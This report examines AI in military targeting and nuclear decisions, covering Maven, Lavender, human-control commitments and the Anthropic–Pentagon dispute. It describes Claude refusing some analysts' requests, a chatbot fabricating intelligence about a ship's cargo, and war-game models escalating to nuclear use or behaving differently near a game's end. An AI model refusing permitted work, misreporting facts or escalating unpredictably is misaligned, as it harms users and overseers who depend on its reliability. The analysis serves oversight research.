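Nobody in these accounts claims that Maven mistook a school for a barracks in a photograph. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Shanahan, who stressed that he had few facts, also thought that people had failed to catch a mistake in an existing database. Such mistakes happened before Maven existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the maps and databases used for targeting did not show that the embassy had moved to that site.

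Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry made the more serious allegation. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that military users' understanding of a tool often differs from what its contract says.

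If the officials are right, the staff thought the software was checking the age of the records, and the company thought the staff were. This is a form of automation bias, since people took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. It can happen without any fault in the program, and a test of Maven's own accuracy would not reveal it.

In July, however, CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If this account is right, the commanders overrode a correct warning rather than trusting a machine too much.

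Both stories may be true, but of different people or different software. The published accounts don't make clear whether the warnings appeared in Maven, or whether the school's own record had one. If most records carried the same warning, commanders could have learned little from it about which targets were dangerous to approve. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 records had been marked as old, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each with a recent image. The work would have taken 300 hours, or ten hours each for 30 analysts. Central Command may not have had 30 people to spare, but the check would have been worth a delay of a day or two.

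AI probably mattered more because of the campaign's speed than because of the software's accuracy. If one site in 200 on the target list is actually a school or a clinic, a staff that prepares 100 targets for the first day will usually include none of them, while a staff that prepares 1,000 should expect to include five. Without Maven, the planners might have started with the 100 most important targets, though the Guard Corps' navy was high enough on the list that Minab could still have been among them.

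### A new check in the software

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Some Central Command staff had thought they were already getting this help. Shanahan had suggested a similar check, such as comparing a target with public maps that mark schools.

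How well the check works depends on what it can search. It might have caught the error at Minab if it could have read the analyst's 2019 note or a commercial map, but not if it could search only the official record. Nobody has said publicly whether the tool used for the note is now connected to the targeting database. A better check may also lead staff to look less carefully, and it would not stop a commander who is willing to approve targets despite a warning.

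The Pentagon's full report might settle several of these points. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told reporters that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline may not help much while the Pentagon maintains that it is still investigating. In June, senators had sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

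### The Chinese ship

The original error at Minab was human, but in another case from the same war a chatbot produced it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN on 18 September that a report circulated that spring had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to prepare an operation against the ship.

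Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of an incident that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret intercepts, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

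CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. The claim about a war is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with a protest rather than war.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That describes the analyst fairly well, but not the officers who read the report. They had no reason to think that a machine had identified the cargo, because the second use of AI had made the answer look like ordinary intelligence, and they trusted it as they would any colleague's report. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless somebody had told them where the claim came from.

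Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources or pass on their doubts. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where information came from. A rule requiring reports to state which claims came from a model and to include the original manifest would address part of this problem, because the next reader could compare the two. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

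Human review prevented the boarding, which counts in favour of keeping people involved. But it did so at the last moment, and perhaps only because seizing a ship takes hours and involves many people who may ask what they are looking for. A missile strike gives people fewer chances to ask. The officials who called off the boarding also had an advantage over those at Minab, because a nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship was unusual enough to make someone curious.

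### Lavender

Maven dealt with a building at Minab. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark individual people as suspected militants, according to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Its April 2024 investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said staff acted as a "rubber stamp" in the early weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

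The officers also said the army knew from a sample check that Lavender had misidentified 10% of the people it marked. This figure can differ a good deal from the error rate for strikes, because a bomb may miss a correctly identified militant or kill his family along with him, and a wrongly marked man may never be attacked. Commentators sometimes repeat the 10% figure as an error rate for strikes, as Feldstein did on the panel.

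If both claims are accurate, the human check caught few mistakes. Among 1,000 marked people, 100 would have been marked by mistake. If 95 of those were men, a reviewer who checked only each person's sex would catch only the other five, however carefully he used his 20 seconds. More time would help only if he had something else to look at, such as the reasons each person was marked.

The army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal conditions. The army and the officers disagree about whether an analyst who opened a file looked for evidence that the mark was wrong, which matters more than whether Lavender is called a database. Outsiders can't resolve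 the dispute, because neither the sample check nor the review records are public.

### A little experience with AI

Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are used to AI tools, may be more inclined to trust them without enough scrutiny. An experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024 suggests a more complicated pattern. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants could revise their answers after seeing advice that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI system.

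People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

In January 2026 Hegseth announced a Pentagon strategy to make AI available to roughly three million military and civilian staff. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, people who have never used such a tool could go from mildly distrusting it to trusting it too much after being given one and an hour's training. Proper training might help them get past that excessive trust.

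However, the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. A trained targeting officer may be more careful, or may be more obedient because a commander is waiting. The Dutch experiments on teachers' assessments found no automation bias, so the effect depends on the task. Defense One (2026) reports newer research from the Wharton business school, in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Shanahan used the same phrase to describe his worry about language models that help rank targets, and he doubted that anyone had independently evaluated these models before the military used them in combat.

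### Speed, accuracy and how to test them

Defenders of systems like Maven first point to the amount of data. Feldstein mentioned a figure of about a million intercepted phone calls a day in Israel's case, far more than analysts can listen to. If analysts can't process everything, they will miss threats, and they may also miss evidence that a target is a school. US officials also argue that speed has military value because rapid strikes stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

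In his defence of Maven, Shanahan worries as much about human bias as about automation, and he thinks people sometimes hold machines to a standard of accuracy that no human team could meet. The officers who chose targets before Maven also worked from old records and were sometimes tired or overconfident. The fair comparison for Maven, as for bail scores, is with the people who would otherwise do the work.

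Even a clear gain in accuracy may not mean fewer deaths. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 targets a day, two of them by mistake, and the same staff with Maven approves 1,000, ten of them by mistake. The error rate halves, but wrongful strikes rise from two to ten a day. If the campaign was going to hit the same 1,000 targets anyway, working by hand would have led to 20 mistakes over ten days, so Maven prevented ten. If it was going to stop after the first 100, Maven added eight. The case for Maven therefore depends on whether the extra targets were worth hitting. Shanahan had doubts about boasting of a thousand targets a day when ten might be enough if they were the right ones.

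He and Feldstein agreed that they would like to see a comparison of people alone, machines alone, and the two together. The Pentagon could do much of this outside a war. Testers could assemble 1,000 real sites whose present use they know, including 50 old barracks that are now schools or clinics. One group of officers would assess the sites with the older tools and another with Maven, and Maven would also rank them by itself. Some officers in each group would get two minutes per site and others half an hour. The results would show how many of the 50 schools and clinics each arrangement accepted as targets, how many genuine military sites it rejected, and how much the extra time helped.

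We would learn less about Lavender from such a test, because it is much harder for testers to establish that a man is not a militant than that a building is a school. The test also couldn't reproduce the pressure of a president's deadline, which the military can only study in its real strikes.

The usual method is battle damage assessment, in which analysts examine what a strike hit. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the panel that a unit other than the one that carried out the attack should do this. If analysts check only whether a missile reached the intended building, Minab counts as a success, because both missiles hit where the planners had aimed them. Calculating an accurate error rate also requires finding out what each building was on the day of the strike, which is difficult in enemy territory and embarrassing if the building was a school. The United States has published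 no such rate for the more than 13,000 targets it hit in Iran.

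## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons: rules that require a human

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Like the officers who approved strikes on mobile targets in Iran, he had only minutes to decide. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he couldn't be sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

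Petrov expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant, which made him a check on the information they received.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. That may be true, because relations with the United States were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But his superiors might also have doubted that a real attack would use only five missiles, or waited for radar to confirm it.

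Petrov's case shows that a person can bring in knowledge that the warning system lacks, but not how reliably people do this. Every alarm of a nuclear attack since 1945 has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time but would miss a real attack. Petrov's reasoning might have misled him in a different false alarm. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack, and someone judging by the number of missiles, as Petrov did, would have believed it. The officers on duty checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

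A better argument for keeping a person between the warning and the launch is that when real attacks are rare, even a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in 500 years. About 500 of every 501 alarms will be false. A state that launched automatically on each alarm would almost certainly start a nuclear war over a false one.

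### Two understandings between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their public summaries of the meeting. This was a political statement that did not define "human control" or provide for inspections or penalties.

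Two years later, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding in a television interview on 20 November 2026. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

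| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" by AI, or only "major" operations |
| What people keep | Control | Involvement |
| Whose account | Both governments' | The American side's |
| Definitions and verification | None | None in Bessent's account |

Bessent's two sentences would lead to different rules. If software chose a single building and fired at it, the first would require a human, but the second might not, because one strike is probably not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". A general who starts a campaign on Monday and lets software choose its targets until Friday has been involved in the campaign without controlling which targets it hit. The American strikes on Iran, including the one on the school in Minab, would have complied with either rule because officers approved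 them.

Mint's report of the same interview adds that Trump said both leaders want regulations on AI. Neither report includes an agreed text or a Chinese version of what Xi accepted, and no Chinese account confirming Bessent's description seems to be public. Bessent has also met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue in which the two governments can notify each other of AI threats. Officials could use it to settle what counts as "major", but Bessent didn't say they would.

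Verification would be difficult even with a detailed treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would have to examine the command system to confirm that a person must approve a launch. That system is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A programmer could also remove the approval step after the inspectors left.

The commitment may hold anyway, because leaders rarely want to give away the power to start a nuclear war. The exception is a state that fears an attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. The final step apparently still required people.

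### Warning and advice before a launch

A ban on AI launch authority applies only to choosing to launch and sending the order, the last steps of the decision. In the earlier steps, software may still gather the data, estimate the chance of an attack and draft the options.

Suppose an AI system estimates a 95% probability that an attack is under way. Its report gives the president eight minutes to respond and lists three ways to retaliate, and she chooses one. Her country has kept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if there was no attack and the list left out the option of waiting. She may not know that software produced the estimate, just as the officers who read the false report about the Chinese ship did not know that software had produced it.

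Some existing commitments also cover the steps before a launch decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to *informing* decisions about nuclear weapons, as well as executing them. This seems to require someone in Petrov's position. But the promise doesn't specify what that person must be able to see, and an officer whose satellite, radar and intelligence summaries all come from one model has no independent source to check it against. A later government can also replace the promise, since it is a statement of policy. In December 2024 Congress passed its own policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement concerns carrying out an order, so it has little bearing on warning.

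Extending the ban to warning systems would have disadvantages too. Software that took account of the sun's position might have rejected the 1983 alarm before Petrov saw it. Software can also compare readings from far more sensors in a few minutes than an officer can, and a leader who trusts the warning has less reason to launch early. A more sensible rule would allow AI in warning systems but require a person who is free to report doubts and at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the AI.

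### What language models do in simulated crises

Since the commitments allow AI to advise, it matters what advice a model would give. Researchers have so far had to study this in war games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, with ten runs per model in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. They often started arms races but rarely launched nuclear attacks. The most violent model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, is not one that a government would sensibly use as an adviser.

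Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. It compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on overall strategy but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. The simulated team discussions were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as committed pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference to the models' choices, so the models were not reliable stand-ins for particular people.

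All those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two fictional nuclear powers. It played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

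In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. About three-quarters of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one. In games with a fixed final turn, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won three-quarters of them. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

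The 95% is not the chance that such a model would recommend nuclear use to a real president. The models were playing leaders, not advisers, in a contest that one side could win. Nothing was at stake, and they may have recognised that it was a game. Payne had no human players in the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under those rules. The sample is also small. Even if the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate from about 76% to nearly 100%, and they were not independent, because the same three models played one another repeatedly.

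These studies show that a model's apparent caution can depend heavily on the setting, the instructions and the time limit. A government could learn more from a trial like Wisconsin's. Officers would work through a simulated crisis with and without an AI system's advice, and the trial would compare how often they escalate or question a planted false warning.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

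For conventional weapons, the main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its central requirement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that such systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

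The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Suppose a commander knows that an area ten kilometres square contains enemy radars and no civilians. She sends a drone to search it for an hour and destroy any radar it detects. This could satisfy the directive because she has decided the place, time and type of target, even though the drone decides which radars to hit.

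The commander may be wrong about the area, and the drone may not stay within her limits, so the directive requires realistic testing. It also requires that a weapon stop or request further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and place.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins the second. Michael Horowitz, whose experiment on trust in AI advice appeared earlier, was a Pentagon official when he told Breaking Defense that a working group assembles the information for these reviewers but doesn't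 make the decision.

The review has two large gaps. First, the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", and as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense. Second, some weapons are exempt. These include operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, which is sensible because nobody could approve each interception in time. They also include most "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. If software proposes 300 targets and an officer accepts the whole list with one click, the officer has arguably selected them, so drones that attack everything on the list could count as semi-autonomous.

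According to Lawfare, the 2023 update changed little of substance and was mainly meant to clarify the policy. Some Pentagon leaders had treated the old version as a barrier to building any autonomous weapons.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published an updated version.

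The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system whose supervisor can only veto its actions would meet that definition, and perhaps so would one whose supervisor corrects the software after a strike. The memorandum keeps commanders responsible for meeting its obligations, but it doesn't specify which decisions a person must make.

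Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions and notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A careful definition would help with the list of 300 targets. For example, it could count a target as selected by an operator only if he had assessed it himself.

In April the Pentagon approved new doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The document may show what the Pentagon wants the revised rules to allow. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a chapter that predicts a move from humans in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need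 for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future. But the official didn't define "critical", so someone has to decide whether one strike among a thousand counts as a critical decision.

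Rules also need staff to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects can't represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, but failures could go unnoticed if nobody monitors a system in use. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

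### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would supply drones and robots to the whole military. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) links the plan to the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties.

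The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Project Agincourt, a team led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, is preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October.

The command's legal basis is still uncertain. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. On that reading, the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a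 similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Under the Pentagon's memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive weapons. That mission doesn't transfer any decision from a person to a machine, and a remotely piloted drone can leave every decision to its pilot. But buying drones in large numbers makes it harder for people to approve each target. Suppose 500 drones each find a possible target within the same ten minutes, and a careful check takes one minute. The unit would need 50 people to check them all in that time. If the enemy jams the radio link, no one can approve a target, and the commander has to choose between drones that abandon the attack and drones that decide on their own whether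 to attack.

The wording of Directive 3000.09 will matter more as the new command succeeds. An official who buys 100,000 drones that can attack without a radio link has already decided much about how far humans will control those attacks, before any commander exercises judgment over the drones.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need specific rules.

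The person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A commander can hardly judge whether an attack will harm too many civilians if she doesn't know where it will happen. The commander hunting for radars dealt with this by choosing an empty area and a short period, but she couldn't do the same in a city.

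The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes much the same position. Under such a treaty, an army could keep a system that shoots down missiles but not a drone that hunts soldiers. The distinction makes sense because a radar gives off a recognisable signal, while a man with a rifle may be a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender.

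American officials have long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. If a drone recognises tanks better than a frightened 19-year-old soldier, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons that target tanks and radars, which the Red Cross would restrict rather than ban. States that expect to fight a better-armed enemy also worry about restricting their own weapons. Ukraine, however, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

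The treaty's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

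The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are fair, because the states agreed for the first time to develop an instrument together, but decisions require consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties can still block it.

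Supporters of a ban have more votes in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees, and the Red Cross cites that resolution as a call to negotiate. Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about this way, without the United States, Russia or China. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise discourage sales and pressure armies that stayed out, but at first it would mostly bind states that already wanted the rules.

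## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on force

States have no agreed treaty on autonomous weapons, but a company that sells software to an army can write limits into its contract. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, did this with the Pentagon. In February 2026 it refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration stopped doing business with the company and declared it a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

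### "All lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which its ordinary terms restrict, but always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

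That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth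 would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system.

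The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here".

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in California and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

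| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

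Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The restrictions had been in place for two years, but officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. They had also given Anthropic no chance to answer their evidence, some of which was wrong. Michael claimed in his assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim.

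Lin also held that openly insisting on a contract term isn't sabotage by an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit applied a looser definition. It reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law didn't require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought the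 majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

On the majority's reading, the law could apply to any major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. A defence secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but judges will rarely question either finding. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

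The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts disagree about speech. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms, while Lin thought the government would not have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. Both could be partly right. A buyer might well remove software over a contract term, but a ban on all trade with the company is easier to explain as punishment.

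On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and two days later it was still pending. Morse thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

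National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the California court made its injunction permanent, while the section 4713 designation remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies may use it.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case, put the argument more carefully. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In a statement published by the institute, he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

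Anthropic's contract gave it no power to stop a particular operation, because the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor switch the model off. If an officer had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had found out, it could have complained, sued or ended the relationship, but only after the operation was over.

Training gives Anthropic something closer to a veto, because a model's refusal takes effect at once. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A refusal can hold up an analyst who urgently needs an intercept summarised, even though nobody at Anthropic knows about her request. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work, and the Pentagon tests each new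 model before deploying it. Testing should reveal the common refusals, but it can't cover every situation in a war.

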